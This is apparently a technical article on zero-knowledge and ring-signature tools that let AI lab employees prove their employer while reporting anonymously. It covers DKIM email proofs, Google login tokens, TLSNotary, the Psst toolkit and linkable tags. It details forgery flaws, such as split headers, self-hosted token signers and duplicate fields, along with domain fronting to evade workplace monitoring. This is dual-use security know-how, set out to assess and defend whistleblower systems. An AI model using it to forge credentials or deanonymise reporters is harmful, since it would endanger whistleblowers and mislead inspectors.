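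Earlier versions of ZK Email were slow at matching patterns because they proved every step of the search, including comparisons that found no match. Londhe and colleagues have the reporter's computer find the match first, then prove only that the path to it follows the pattern. The pattern ab\*c, for example, means an "a", any number of "b"s and a "c". For the text "abbc", the proof covers four moves: "a" leads from the start to state 1, each "b" leads from state 1 back to itself, and "c" leads from state 1 to the end. The faster of their two versions made pattern proofs two to six times quicker.

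*ZK Email Noir* (Fisch, Kobakhidze and Yang, 2024) reports an audit of an early version of one of the project's libraries, which found a critical flaw that let people prove a false sender. Some servers sign headers that continue on a second line, but the library treated the first line as the whole field. A sender could put a false address before the line break and the real one after it. An employee of the lab could perhaps have passed as the head of testing this way, although an outsider would still have needed an email with the lab's signature. The auditors found several other serious flaws in three weeks and expected more remained.

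The formal statement also doesn't mention a report, so it would let anyone copy a valid proof onto a different report. ZK Email's demonstration of proving ownership of a Twitter account had the same problem, and ZK Email solved it by adding the user's cryptocurrency address to the proof's inputs. A whistleblower's software could add the hash of the report instead. Because no other step uses this input, the compiler may delete it as unnecessary. ZK Email prevents this by including a calculation that squares the input.

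### What the anonymity theorem covers

Londhe and colleagues define anonymity with a guessing game like the one for group signatures. In their version, the attacker writes two emails that reveal the same text under the chosen pattern. The server signs one of them, someone turns it into a proof, and the attacker has to guess which email was used.

They prove that ZK Email meets this definition if the proof system is zero-knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof depends only on the public statement, which is the same for both emails. The attacker in the game knows every word of both, as an employer with a mail archive would. The argument holds even if the attacker has the server's signing key, so the lab, which holds that key, couldn't identify the email from the proof.

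But the theorem covers only proofs that reveal identical text. If 3,000 employees could all produce a proof that reveals "examplelab.com" and nothing else, the proof gives no reason to suspect any one of them. If the pattern also reveals "Dangerous Capability Testing, London" from the end of the email, there are six candidates. The theorem guarantees no anonymity to someone whose revealed text is unique.

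Revealing an email's timestamp is especially dangerous. Londhe and colleagues give a pattern for extracting the signing time, which could show that an email existed before a deadline. But if the lab's staff send 100,000 signed emails in a ten-hour day, the server signs about three per second, so revealing the exact second would leave about three emails to check. The reporter could instead reveal only the first three of the timestamp's ten digits, which narrows the time to a period of about 116 days and still shows roughly when the sender had a work account.

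Even without a timestamp, the public key shows roughly when the server signed the email, because companies replace their keys from time to time. The paper describes a variant in which the verifier publishes a short summary of many acceptable keys and the reporter proves that one of them signed the email, without showing which. The verifier could include all of the lab's keys from the past five years. It could also include the keys of several AI companies, letting someone report an industry-wide practice without naming their employer, provided the pattern didn't reveal the domain.

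The paper also proves linkability, which here means only that one email and one pattern can't produce two different revealed texts. This property doesn't let a verifier recognise a repeat sender.

### Speed, size and the choice of proof system

Londhe and colleagues measured two proof systems, Groth16 and UltraHonk, on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip:

| | Groth16 | UltraHonk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the secret values | 1.3 to 4.8 s | 0.25 to 1.5 s |
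| Making the proof | 6.9 to 33.0 s | 3.8 to 15.1 s |
| Checking the proof | 188 ms | 1.7 to 5.8 s |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes | 14,080 bytes |
| New set-up with secret random numbers for each pattern | Yes | No, one set-up serves all patterns |

The longest times are for emails with up to 2,048 bytes of headers and 4,096 bytes of body. The paper's introduction cites proofs in as little as 3.8 seconds and verification in about 200 milliseconds, but the first figure is for UltraHonk and the second is for Groth16. A separate comparison in the paper gives UltraHonk proving times a little over half as long, from 2.15 seconds for a small email to 7.8 seconds for the largest.

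A whistleblower could tolerate any of these times, so the set-up is a better reason to choose between the systems. As with Cinderella and Crescent, anyone who kept the random numbers from a Groth16 set-up could forge proofs. Groth16 also needs a new set-up for each pattern, and an inspectorate should not trust a proof from a reporter who designed their own pattern and ran the set-up alone. The inspectorate could prepare a few patterns in advance with several independent organisations, or it could accept UltraHonk proofs, which are larger and also depend on secret random numbers but need only one set-up for all patterns.

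A whistleblower can make the proof on their own computer or on a remote server offered by ZK Email. The server is faster than a web browser, but it has to receive the secret inputs, which include the signed headers with the whistleblower's name and address. According to ZK Email's *Overview v1*, the service stores these inputs before and during the computation. A whistleblower should therefore make the proof on their own computer, even if it takes several minutes.

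A proof made this way wouldn't itself identify the user, but monitoring software on a company laptop could record that they had saved a raw email and opened a website for making proofs. ZK Email has claimed that not even a mail server or a program that records keystrokes could identify the user, which is too strong for someone using a company laptop.

### When the employer controls the signing key

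Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers at both ends are honest. That is reasonable when someone uses a bank's email to prove a payment, but a whistleblower's email comes from the lab they are accusing. The lab either runs its own mail server or pays a provider to run it under the lab's instructions.

The lab could therefore write and sign an email from an employee who doesn't exist, and use it to make a valid proof without ever sending it. An administrator with access to the key or an intruder who stole it could do the same. The proof guarantees only that the lab's key signed the email, not that a real employee sent it.

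How much this matters depends on what the report says. A company has little reason to forge evidence of its own crimes, though it might plant a false accusation that it can easily disprove in order to cast doubt on a similar true one. It is more likely to forge reassurance. If inspectors asked an AI lab's staff for anonymous comments on a disputed safety test, the lab could send 200 messages saying the test had gone well, each with a valid proof of employment. Inspectors should give such proofs much less weight when the report suits the employer.

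The possibility of forgery also gives the lab an excuse to dismiss a true report. A spokesperson can say that an intruder or a disgruntled administrator must have made the proof, and nobody can rule that out from the proof alone. The accusation's credibility would then depend on its other evidence.

Contractors may also be able to sign a lab's email. ZK Email's *Create Blueprint* gives the example of an Uber receipt with two DKIM signatures, one from an Uber subdomain and one from Mailgun, a company that sends bulk email for others. If a verifier accepted every key that appears on the lab's mail, people at a marketing contractor might pass as AI researchers. The verifier therefore needs to keep an up-to-date list of the domains and selectors that the lab uses for staff mail.

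### Mail from a work address and mail from the employer

A valid proof that an email came from examplelab.com shows only that the person making the proof has a copy of the email, not that they work there. Rejected job applicants have emails from the lab too, as do journalists who have heard from its press office. To prove employment, the whistleblower needs an email that only an employee would be likely to have, and the pattern has to reveal enough of it to show this.

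One option is to send a new email from a work account to a personal one. If the verifier supplies a fresh code and the reporter types it in the subject line, the proof can show that someone with a current work account sent that code. The pattern would have to reject subjects that begin with "Re:", because otherwise an outsider could email the code to the help desk and use the automatic reply.

The lab's mail log would probably contain the same code next to the sender's name. The reporter could hide the code by instead putting a hash of it and a secret random number in the subject, then proving in zero knowledge that the hash was made from the code. The subject would still look like a string of random characters, which would be unusual in an email sent to oneself the week before a leak.

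An email with an ordinary subject line still leaves a log entry with the sender, recipient and time. Suppose 4% of the lab's staff email a personal account on any given day, and the report describes the test result that only nine people had seen. If the company guesses the right day, there is a 72% chance that none of the other eight emailed a personal account that day, leaving the whistleblower as the only suspect. Sending the email months earlier would make the log much less useful, but few people plan to blow the whistle that far ahead.

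A reporter can avoid creating this entry by using mail that the employer has already sent. Every employee receives all-staff announcements, and a proof could reveal the recipient "all-staff@examplelab.com" and part of the subject. The anonymity set would then be everyone on the mailing list. A proof using an announcement to the testers' list would show the reporter's role and leave 40 candidates, plus any managers and administrators who could read it.

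The difficulty is getting the raw file. A mail program may already have saved it on the employee's work laptop, but copying it to another computer can leave a record. Forwarding the email normally doesn't help, because that creates a new email without the original signature. Some internal mail may have no signature, since it never passes through the server that signs outgoing messages. ZK Email found that messages people send to themselves have none.

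Email that the lab sent to an employee's personal address is the safest kind to use. The employee may have received it years ago, and making a proof from it adds nothing to the lab's mail log. But a job offer doesn't show that the person accepted, and a message about parking might have gone to a visitor. A notice about the staff pension would be better evidence of employment.

| Email | Evidence of employment | New trace at the employer |
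|---|---|---|
| Sent from work to a personal account, with the verifier's code | Strong, and shows a current account | A log entry that may identify the reporter |
| All-staff announcement, received at work | Good, unless someone passed it on | Possibly a record of copying the file |
| Job offer, received at a personal address | Weak, because some people decline | None in the mail log |
| Staff pension notice, received at a personal address | Good for the time of the notice | None in the mail log |

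Anyone who has the raw file of one of these emails can make the same proof, so the email doesn't work like a secret key that only one person holds. An employee can share the file by attaching it to a message. ZK Email also acknowledges that anyone with access to the receiving mail server can make proofs from other people's mail. At the lab, a mail administrator with no knowledge of testing could use an announcement emailed to the testers to pass as one of them.

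### Whether a mail archive could identify the email

The anonymity theorem applies only if the public statement contains nothing beyond the key, the pattern and the revealed text. The paper describes an exception that could expose a reporter.

SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes. After each block it produces a 256-bit intermediate hash, which it combines with the next block. Proving this calculation in zero knowledge is slow, and a heavily formatted email body can be very long. Londhe and colleagues therefore let the reporter's computer hash most of the body outside the proof. The proof starts from the resulting intermediate hash and covers only the last few blocks. If a body has 782 blocks and the relevant sentence is near the end, the proof might cover only the last 20.

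This doesn't help a forger, because the calculation still has to end at the body hash that the server signed. But according to the paper, the prover supplies the intermediate hash as a *public* input. If so, the lab could hash every email body in its archive and look for the same value. The search would be easy, since hashing a body produces all its intermediate hashes. If the lab's 3,000 staff each handle 100 emails a day with an average body of 50 kilobytes, a year's archive holds 3.75 terabytes. A computer that reads and hashes one gigabyte per second would finish in just over an hour.

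A match would almost certainly identify the email if no other email began with the same text. If all 3,000 staff received an announcement with the same body, the match would reveal only which announcement the reporter used. But many bulk emails contain a personal greeting or a different tracking link for each recipient. If either came before the last few blocks, the intermediate hash would be unique to one person.

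The released code doesn't seem to publish the intermediate hash. In a tutorial from ZK Email (2024), the hash is an ordinary input to the proof, and inputs are private by default. The February 2025 version of the project's main package, *@zk-email/circuits* (ZK Email, 2025), also takes the hash as an input and doesn't list it among the outputs. The package stores the hash as 32 values, one for each byte, but the Groth16 proofs that Londhe and colleagues measured had only 20 public inputs. The word "public" in the paper is therefore probably a mistake, or refers to a different version.

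It could still mislead a programmer. ZK Email's package is a set of components, and whoever builds an application from them decides which inputs to publish. The software writes all the public values to a separate file, which a reporter can check before sending a proof. An unexplained series of 32 numbers between 0 and 255 would be a warning sign. It is safer to prove something about the headers alone, which the package allows. The headers include the sender's domain, the mailing list and the subject. Leaving out the body also cut the Groth16 proof time from 8.3 seconds to 7.0.

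An archive creates a similar risk if the application publishes a nullifier made from the DKIM signature, as Fisch and colleagues describe, because the lab could hash every archived signature and find the one that matches.

### Old mail and expired keys

Companies typically replace their DKIM keys every six months to two years. Old emails remain signed, but the old public key may disappear from the DNS, and a verifier then needs another way to know that the key belonged to the lab. An inspectorate could keep its own record by looking up the lab's keys every day from several countries. It would have to learn the selectors from real emails, because the DNS has no simple list of them.

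DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, which would let anyone prove later that a key was genuine. ZK Email reported that only about 200 of the 100,000 most popular websites used it. For the rest, someone who can interfere with the verifier's connection could substitute a false key. Looking the key up from several places makes this harder, but it doesn't protect against the lab, which controls its own DNS records.

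If the verifier keeps accepting old keys, former employees can also make proofs. Someone who left the lab in 2024 with a signed staff notice in their personal account can still use it in 2026, and the lab can't make that email expire. This also helps current staff hide. If 300 people leave each year and the verifier accepts five years of keys without asking for a date, the anonymity set could grow from 3,000 to about 4,500. An inspectorate that wanted evidence of current employment would have to ask for a recent date.

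Old signatures can harm everyone else, because they let thieves prove that stolen emails are genuine. In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green therefore proposed that mail providers publish their secret DKIM keys once they had stopped using them. A receiving server needs to check a signature only when the email arrives. Anyone could then use the published keys to forge an old email with a valid signature, so the signature on a stolen email would no longer prove that it was genuine.

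It would also make whistleblowers' proofs from those emails worthless. If the lab replaced its key every six months and published the old secret key a month later, a reporter would have seven months to use an email from the key's first day but only one month to use an email from its last. The lab could truthfully present this policy as a privacy measure, since it would also protect staff whose mail was stolen. Publishing the key wouldn't expose anyone who had already made a proof, because the anonymity doesn't depend on the signing key being secret.

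ZK Email has not found a mail server that publishes its old secret keys. It has considered paying a bounty to anyone who submits a published secret key, so that its software could stop accepting the matching public key. It hesitated partly because organisations could then opt out of ZK Email by publishing their secret keys. But continuing to accept the public key after its secret key was published would be worse, since anyone could then pass as an employee.

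A proof is still good evidence after the lab's secret DKIM key becomes public if the reporter published the proof's hash beforehand. They don't need to have written the report by then. They can generate a new key pair, include its public key in the proof in place of the report's hash, and publish the hash of the proof. If they later decide to report something, they can sign the report with the matching secret key.

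## Proofs from login tokens and web sessions

An email proof depends on a key that the reporter's employer controls. If the example lab's staff have Google accounts for work, Google can vouch for them instead. When they use "Sign in with Google" on an outside website, Google sends the site a *login token*, a signed statement about their account. An employee can turn that token into a zero-knowledge proof of where they work. The lab can't forge Google's signature, but it can usually see which websites its staff sign in to.

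### What a login token contains

Most login tokens are JSON Web Tokens, the format that Crescent accepts. Each has a header that names the signature method, a list of facts, and a signature over both. A sample Google token that mempirate (2025) reproduces includes these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Google's sign-in service | Who signed the token |
| aud | An identifier that Google assigned | The application that the user signed in to |
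| sub | A 29-digit number | Google's permanent number for the user |
| email | A work address | The user's account |
| hd | example.com | The organisation's domain |
| iat and exp | 1353601026 and 1353604926 | When the token was issued and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| nonce | 0394852-3190485-2490358 | A value that the application chose |

This token was valid for 65 minutes. The nonce is meant to stop thieves from reusing old tokens. The application picks a new value for each sign-in and expects to get the same value back. Google signs whatever value the application picks, so an application can get Google's signature on data it chooses, alongside the user's email address.

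### Turning a sign-in into an anonymous post

StealthNote is a message board where people post anonymously as members of their organisation. According to its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *StealthNote*, it works with Google Workspace, the version of Google's services that organisations buy for their staff. A tester at the example lab would use it like this:

1. The tester's browser makes a temporary key pair and hashes the public key.
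2. StealthNote sends this hash to Google as the nonce.
3. The tester signs in with their work account, and Google returns a signed token that contains the hash.
4. The browser makes a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed the token, that the email address ends in examplelab.com, and that the nonce matches the temporary public key.
5. The tester signs a post with the temporary secret key.
6. StealthNote's server checks the proof and the signature, then publishes them with the post so that readers can repeat the checks.

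The tester can sign any number of posts until the temporary key expires, but readers can see that posts signed with the same key have the same author. *zkLogin* (2024) uses the same technique for cryptocurrency payments and treats the token as a certificate for the temporary key.

A simpler design puts a hash of the message in the nonce. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) says the message board works this way, and Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a whistleblowing platform that does the same with a whole report. This ties the proof directly to the report, but the reporter has to sign in again after any change to the text.

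The simpler design also lets Google identify the reporter. Fischietto's proof reveals the organisation's domain and the nonce, and Google received that nonce from a named account. If Google kept a record of the nonce, a court could order the company to look up the account. Hiding the nonce wouldn't help, because anyone could calculate it by hashing the published report. A nonce made by hashing a temporary public key has the same weakness if nothing secret is hashed with the key, since the key appears with every post.

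The solution, used in zkLogin, is to hash the key together with a secret random number. Suppose the temporary public key is 13, the random number is 5, and a toy hash adds them modulo 11 to give the nonce 7. Google sees this nonce at sign-in and the key when the report appears. But a colleague whose nonce was 2 could have used the same key with the random number 0, and every other possible nonce also fits the key for some random number. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the tester knows a number connecting the key to the nonce in their token, without revealing the number or the nonce.

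Nozee, an earlier message board, used tokens that its users already had. The user signed in to ChatGPT with a work email address, and a browser extension copied the token that OpenAI's website sent with its requests (Guo and Chung, 2023, *Nozee*). OpenAI's was the only site Guo and Chung found whose tokens were easy to copy and contained the user's email address. The anonymity set was therefore limited to colleagues who also used ChatGPT. For OpenAI's own staff, the employer's sign-in system would have issued the token.

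Nozee's users couldn't put a key or a message in the nonce, because the token came from an ordinary ChatGPT sign-in. The proof's public values were the domain, the signing key and the time. None of these identified the post, so anyone who copied a proof could attach it to different text, and readers had to trust Nozee's server to prevent this. The extension also passed the token to Nozee's page in the web address, which browsers normally save in their history. An employer that searched the laptop might therefore find the token, which included the user's email address.

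### How long the proofs take and which accounts work

Guo and Chung's proof took 47 seconds and 4.8 gigabytes of memory when they ran it from the command line on a MacBook Air. On the Nozee website, where the browser first had to download a file of about 600 megabytes, making a proof usually took 30 seconds to a minute. Mopro, a project that adapts zero-knowledge proofs for phones, found that StealthNote's proof took 37.3 seconds in a browser, 2.0 seconds in a program on a Mac, and 2.6 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro.

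Availability is a bigger concern than speed. StealthNote was online in April 2025, when mempirate wrote about it, and Mopro's team built a phone version for a programming contest that spring. Guo and Chung presented Nozee as a proof of concept. They alone had generated the secret random numbers for its Groth16 set-up, which would have let them forge proofs. Any change to OpenAI's tokens could also have stopped the extension from working. A reporter should check that someone still maintains a service like these before relying on it.

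As with DKIM, an inspectorate would have to keep its own record of old public keys. Google changes its signing keys roughly every two weeks, according to Stellar (2026), much more often than companies change their DKIM keys.

Proofs also differ in how they establish the employer. StealthNote takes the domain from the email field, according to mempirate, while Fischietto uses the hd field. The hd field is better evidence, because Google includes it only for accounts that an organisation manages. Anyone can open a personal Google account with an address from another mail provider. If the example lab used Microsoft for its mail, an employee could have opened a Google account with their work address and might still be able to sign in after leaving.

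### How someone could fake an employer

The most widely used system of this kind is zkLogin, which lets people authorise cryptocurrency payments by signing in with Google or a similar service. Its users had made over 7.6 million transactions by March 2025. In 2023 three zkSecurity consultants spent six person-weeks auditing its software and found no important security issues. Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog (2026), in *Analysis and Vulnerabilities in zkLogin*, found several serious flaws without breaking any cryptography. They looked beyond the proof, at how the system reads tokens, whose signatures it accepts and who handles the tokens.

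An outsider could fake an employer most easily by signing the login token themselves. *zkLogin*, Celi's blog post about the research, explains that zkLogin's reference software accepts any sign-in service hosted on Amazon Cognito whose address fits a fixed pattern. Anyone can open such a service and use it to sign a token for head.of.testing@examplelab.com. A proof that showed only the email domain would then look genuine.

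This flaw would be worse in a proof of employment than in a payment system. zkLogin hashes the signer's name into each user's payment address, so a token from a false signer would normally lead to a new, empty account. A verifier that checks only the domain has no such safeguard. StealthNote avoids the problem by accepting only Google's keys. Fischietto's design allows other sign-in services, so its verifiers would need a list of which services to accept for each company.

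A second way would be to exploit how the software reads the token. zkLogin's proof searches for a few field names and takes the text between the quotation marks that follow, rather than parsing the whole token. It also accepts tokens in which the same field appears twice. If an employment proof worked this way, a token with one hd field for a small bakery and another for examplelab.com could be accepted as proof of employment at either.

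Google wouldn't normally sign a token like that, but users choose some of the text in their tokens, such as their display name. An outsider could set their name to text that resembles an hd field. If the software misjudged where the name ended, the outsider would pass as an employee of the lab, much as a line break let people fake the sender in early email proofs. *Prezta* (2026) prevents this by running a complete, standard parser inside the proof, and reports that for tokens with up to ten fields this is about as efficient as a special-purpose method.

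Celi and colleagues also found that zkLogin doesn't firmly tie a token to the application that requested it. An employment proof with the same flaw would let the owners of other websites impersonate the lab's staff. Suppose a tester uses their Google account to sign in to a site for ordering lunch. The site's owner could make a temporary key and put its hash in the nonce for that sign-in. Google would return a token that links the owner's key to the tester's account, and the owner could then post as an employee of the lab.

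To prevent this, the proof has to show that the aud field contains the identifier of the reporting application. The checks that mempirate and Lisa A. list for StealthNote don't include this one. It would be sensible for an inspectorate to test for it before accepting such proofs.

Another weakness of zkLogin could expose a whistleblower, though it wouldn't help a forger. In every deployment that Celi's team examined, users sent the whole token, often including their name and email address, to an outside server that made the proof. The server couldn't make payments, because it never received the temporary secret key, but it could see whose token it was. StealthNote, Nozee and Fischietto make the proof in the user's browser.

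The researchers told zkLogin's designers about the flaws in November 2025. According to Celi's slides, *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy*, the developers replied that they assume signers are honest and that they would add full parsing. That assumption is reasonable for Google but not for a service that anyone can set up quickly.

### What the employer's administrator sees

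The proof hides the reporter's name, but the sign-in that produced the token can still identify the reporter. The lab manages its employees' Google accounts, and Google gives the lab's administrators a record of how staff use them.

Google's guide for administrators, *Access Evaluation log events*, lists what they can see when someone signs in to an outside application. The log includes the user's email address, the application's name, the date and time to the second, the user's IP address and the kinds of data requested. The guide's example is a sign-in to Reddit that requests only the user's identity, email address and profile. Google logs identical events only once in 24 hours, so the log omits repeat visits in that period but still records the first.

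A second log, described in Google's *OAuth log events*, records which outside applications each employee has authorised. Administrators can set alerts on it, so the lab could receive a message whenever someone connects a work account to StealthNote. The lab could also block the application.

Companies that use Microsoft accounts have similar records, because Microsoft logs every sign-in through its Entra service, including who signed in, which application they used and what they gained access to. Nobody can change or delete the entries, so a sympathetic administrator couldn't remove one to protect a colleague.

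These logs can greatly shrink the anonymity set. Suppose 150 of the lab's 3,000 staff each sign in to StealthNote once during a year. The log then cuts the number of candidates from 3,000 to 150. The proof also reveals which of Google's keys signed the token, and each key is in use for only about two weeks, so the lab can narrow the list to about six people. If the report describes the test result that only nine people had seen, probably only one of those nine will be on the list.

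The reporter could hide the two-week period by proving that one of many Google keys signed the token, without showing which, as in the email proofs. The proof would still narrow the candidates to the 150 staff who use the service. If using the service is unrelated to what staff know, there is a 66% chance that none of the other eight people who saw the result is among the 150.

Nozee was much safer in this respect. Its users signed in to ChatGPT, so the lab's log would have recorded only that they used a popular product. A new system could get the same protection with tokens from an application that nearly everyone at the lab signs in to for another reason, such as booking meeting rooms. The application would have to prepare a temporary key for every user at sign-in, since nobody can add one to the token later.

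### Proving what a website shows

A reporter can avoid signing in to anything new by proving what a website already shows them. For example, a tester's LinkedIn account might show that LinkedIn has verified their examplelab.com address. A screenshot of that page is easy to fake, and so is a saved copy of the encrypted connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, uses keys that the browser and the website both hold, so a user can rewrite the record, as mempirate points out.

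TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by involving the verifier in the connection:

1. The reporter's computer and the verifier's jointly act as the browser. They use *multi-party computation*, which lets two parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs.
2. The reporter chooses which parts of the website's reply to reveal.
3. The verifier checks that those parts came from the website during that session.

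Neither the reporter nor the verifier holds the browser's full key during the session, so the reporter can't forge the website's reply and the verifier can't read what the reporter keeps hidden. On the website's side, the session looks like an ordinary visit.

If the verifier can't take part in the session, a third party called a *notary* takes part instead and signs the result. A newspaper's readers would need a notary because they can't all join the reporter's visit to LinkedIn. A general-purpose notary sees the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of exchanges and the type of encryption, but not the content or which website was visited. Readers who rely on a notary have to trust it not to help the reporter cheat, so TLSNotary's description of the protocol as having no trust assumptions is true only for a verifier who takes part.

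PSE, the group developing the software, says its roadmap is 75% complete and had planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026. Work on full support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the encryption protocol, is paused. IPTF warns that such proofs stop working when a website changes its page structure. The joint calculation also transfers far more data than the page itself, which a company might notice on its network, so a reporter should use a private computer and a home connection.

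### The Psst toolkit

Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers come forward together, already runs the Psst Safe, where people can deposit encrypted information. Manifund's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action* describes the initial audience as workers at large technology and AI companies, and people who work where technology meets government. Psst asks depositors a few questions so its legal team can assess the case.

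In 2025 Psst worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on ways to check where depositors work and to hold reports until colleagues submit similar ones. The engineer Nora Trapp describes the results in *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The team built several checks because no single check would suit every whistleblower.

The first check uses TLSNotary and a LinkedIn or GitHub account, where many people have already verified a work email address. A browser extension proves that the account has a verified address at the company, without collecting the user's name. Former employees who verified their address before leaving can also pass, so the check doesn't show that someone still works there. The proof leaves nothing in the employer's mail log, but an employee who hasn't yet verified their address would have to do so first, and the log would record the site's confirmation email.

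Trapp writes that the process runs entirely on the user's device. This can't be quite right, because TLSNotary always needs a second computer as the verifier or notary. A reporter should find out who operates that computer.

The second check uses an email's DKIM signature. The tool generates a random grocery list, which serves the same purpose as the verifier's code in an email proof. The employee emails the list from their work address to a personal one, then downloads the email and uploads it to the tool. The tool's server checks the signature and the list, and issues a credential showing that the holder has an address at the company.

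A grocery list looks much less suspicious in the lab's mail log than a verification code. But the tool's code is public, so the lab could look up the grocery items it uses and search its mail archive for messages made up entirely of them. The server also receives the email with the sender's address, which a zero-knowledge proof would have hidden, so the employee has to trust the server's operator not to keep a copy.

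The third check uses the reporter's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. Large organisations often have their own blocks of addresses. Apple, for example, has all of the about 16.8 million addresses that begin with 17. If someone connects from one of these, Psst's server can issue a signed token stating that an anonymous user was recently on Apple's network.

This works only on the company's network, where the company can normally see which sites the employee visits. The tool therefore hides the connection to Psst with *domain fronting*. The browser connects to a harmless website hosted on a large content delivery network, which serves many websites from the same computers. The request inside the encrypted connection is addressed to Psst, and the content delivery network forwards it there, so the company sees only a visit to the harmless site.

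Many companies install software on staff laptops that decrypts web traffic to look for leaks, and this software would reveal the real destination despite the disguise. The tool also needs a provider that still allows domain fronting, which Google and Amazon blocked on their own networks in 2018.

The network check is also the weakest evidence. Visitors, contractors and cleaners may use the same network as AI researchers, and smaller companies often have no address block of their own. Trapp argues that few outsiders pose as insiders at large companies and agencies, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out those who do. That may be enough for Psst, whose staff assess each case. An inspectorate that wanted proof of access to dangerous-capability tests would learn very little from a network check.

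| Check | What it proves | What the employer could find | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn or GitHub | The person verified a work address at some point | Nothing new, if they use their own computer and network | Prototype browser extension |
| Grocery list | The person can send mail from a work address now | An email to a personal account | Live demonstration |
| Network address | The person was recently on the company's network | A visit to an ordinary website, or to Psst if the company decrypts traffic | Prototype |

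### Holding reports until colleagues come forward

Psst also wanted a way for several people to speak up without exposing whoever went first. The reporter labels the report with a company and an issue, and the Applied Social Media Lab gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue. The report stays sealed until enough others arrive with the same labels. The team's *Rendezvous Protocol* does this in four steps:

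1. The reporter's computer encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it.
2. It splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations, along with the labels and a credential from one of the checks.
3. When enough reports have the same labels, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
4. The recipient combines the fragments and decrypts the reports.

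The recipient needs only some of the fragments to put the encrypted report together. If there were five servers and any three fragments were enough, two servers could fail or refuse to cooperate without blocking the report. The recipient can also identify a server that sends a false fragment. Three dishonest servers could put the encrypted report together early, but they couldn't read it without Psst's secret key. If Psst joined them, they could read it before any colleague had come forward.

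The servers have to see the labels to match them, so an intruder on one server might learn that someone had reported the example lab over AI safety, but not what they had written. The team also explored matching the labels inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect. That would require trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips. The Rendezvous Protocol has a working prototype and a white paper.

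Waiting for a match protects the first reporter but could be dangerous if the problem is urgent. Suppose one of the nine people who saw the lab's test result submits a report, and each of the other eight has a 10% chance of doing so within a year. If nobody else at the lab uses the same labels, the report has a 43% chance of still being sealed at the end of the year. A reporter who believes the lab is about to release a dangerous model would do better to contact an inspectorate or a journalist directly.

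The labels are also broad. A report about a hidden test result and another about weak computer security could both count as "AI safety" at the same company, and the store would release them together even though neither supports the other.

The store also serves its purpose only if the matching reports come from different people. An impatient employee could submit one report with a LinkedIn proof and a second with a grocery list. Unless the servers can link both credentials to the same person, they will count this as a match and release the reports.

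## Duplicate reports, replies and later proof of authorship

Suppose an inspectorate receives three anonymous reports that the example lab hid a test result, each with a valid proof that its author is one of the 40 testers. With ordinary ring signatures or BBS proofs, the inspectorate can't tell whether three testers noticed the problem or one tester wrote all three reports. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had the same difficulty, and it would also arise in Psst's matching store.

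### Tags that reveal a repeat sender

A *linkable ring signature* includes a tag that stays the same when one member of the group signs twice. Liu, Wei and Wong (2004), in *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups*, proposed one that needs no group manager. They used it to design an electronic voting system with no registration phase, in which a repeated tag would expose anyone who voted twice.

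The tag uses a second base, h, alongside the g of the earlier examples. A member with secret key x and public key y = gˣ publishes

T = hˣ

The signer must also prove that T comes from the same x as one of the public keys in the ring, without revealing which one. In the circular scheme described earlier, the verifier computed R = gˢ·yᵉ for each member. The linkable version adds R′ = hˢ·Tᵉ, and both values go into the hash that produces the next member's challenge. Only someone whose secret key matches both T and one member's y can close the ring.

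The three members in that example had the secret keys 3, 5 and 7. With p = 23, their tags in two separate matters would be:

| Member | Secret key | Tag for the hidden test result (h = 3) | Tag for a security complaint (h = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 16 |

If three reports about the hidden result carry the tags 13, 4 and 13, two people wrote them.

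The lab must not be able to choose h. If it picked 4, which is g², every tag would be the square of the member's public key. The lab could then square the public keys 8, 9 and 13 modulo 23 and see which result matched the tag in the report. Hashing a public label to produce h prevents this, because nobody then knows which power of g equals h.

In the 2004 scheme, h is a hash of the list of keys in the ring. A tester could therefore leave one colleague out of the ring, get a new tag and pass for two people. An honest reporter's follow-up would also get a new tag if the inspectorate had updated its staff list since the first report. It is safer for the inspectorate to choose the ring's members and compute h from a label for the matter, such as "example lab, capability testing, 2026".

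A lab that seizes a tester's secret key can find that tester's reports, as with direct anonymous attestation, which uses the same kind of tag. Someone with a large quantum computer could find them using only the public keys. *Lattice-Based Linkable Ring Signatures for Anonymous and Accountable Whistleblowing* (Pareek, Gangopadhyay and Gangopadhyay, 2025) proposes a version based on lattice mathematics, which should resist quantum computers but can't protect a tester whose secret key the lab has found.

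Credentials can carry similar tags, usually called nullifiers. The general formula is

N = F(k, matter)

where k is a secret that belongs to one person, and F is a hash or another function whose result nobody can predict without k. The reporter publishes N and proves in zero knowledge that it comes from the secret in their credential.

Each person must have only one such secret. Shroyer's *Wispy* describes anonymous polls for workplace groups on the messaging app Signal, using a tag computed from the voter's secret key and a random number from the server. But in the published steps, the voter's program generates a new key pair for each vote and never proves that it matches the one the voter enrolled with. A program that followed those steps literally would let one person vote any number of times.

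### Why the tag should change with the matter

A permanent tag would be simpler, but it would link all of a person's reports. Suppose a tester reports the hidden test result in March, an unlocked server room in the London office in June, and a dispute about parental leave in September. The first report could have come from any of 40 people, and the second narrows the group to six. If only one of those six has taken parental leave, the third identifies the reporter. *Today's ring signatures and related tools*, on LessWrong, compares linking tags to the way websites recognise visitors by account or IP address. This is a concern for people with good reasons to write under more than one name.

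*PLATRS* (2026), a signature scheme for blockchains with approved members, computes each tag from an event identifier. The identifier is a hash of four labels, including the authorisation and the resource involved. A second attempt to use the same authorisation gets the same tag, while a different authorisation gets an unrelated one. (The scheme also has an authority that can identify signers, which a whistleblower would want to avoid.)

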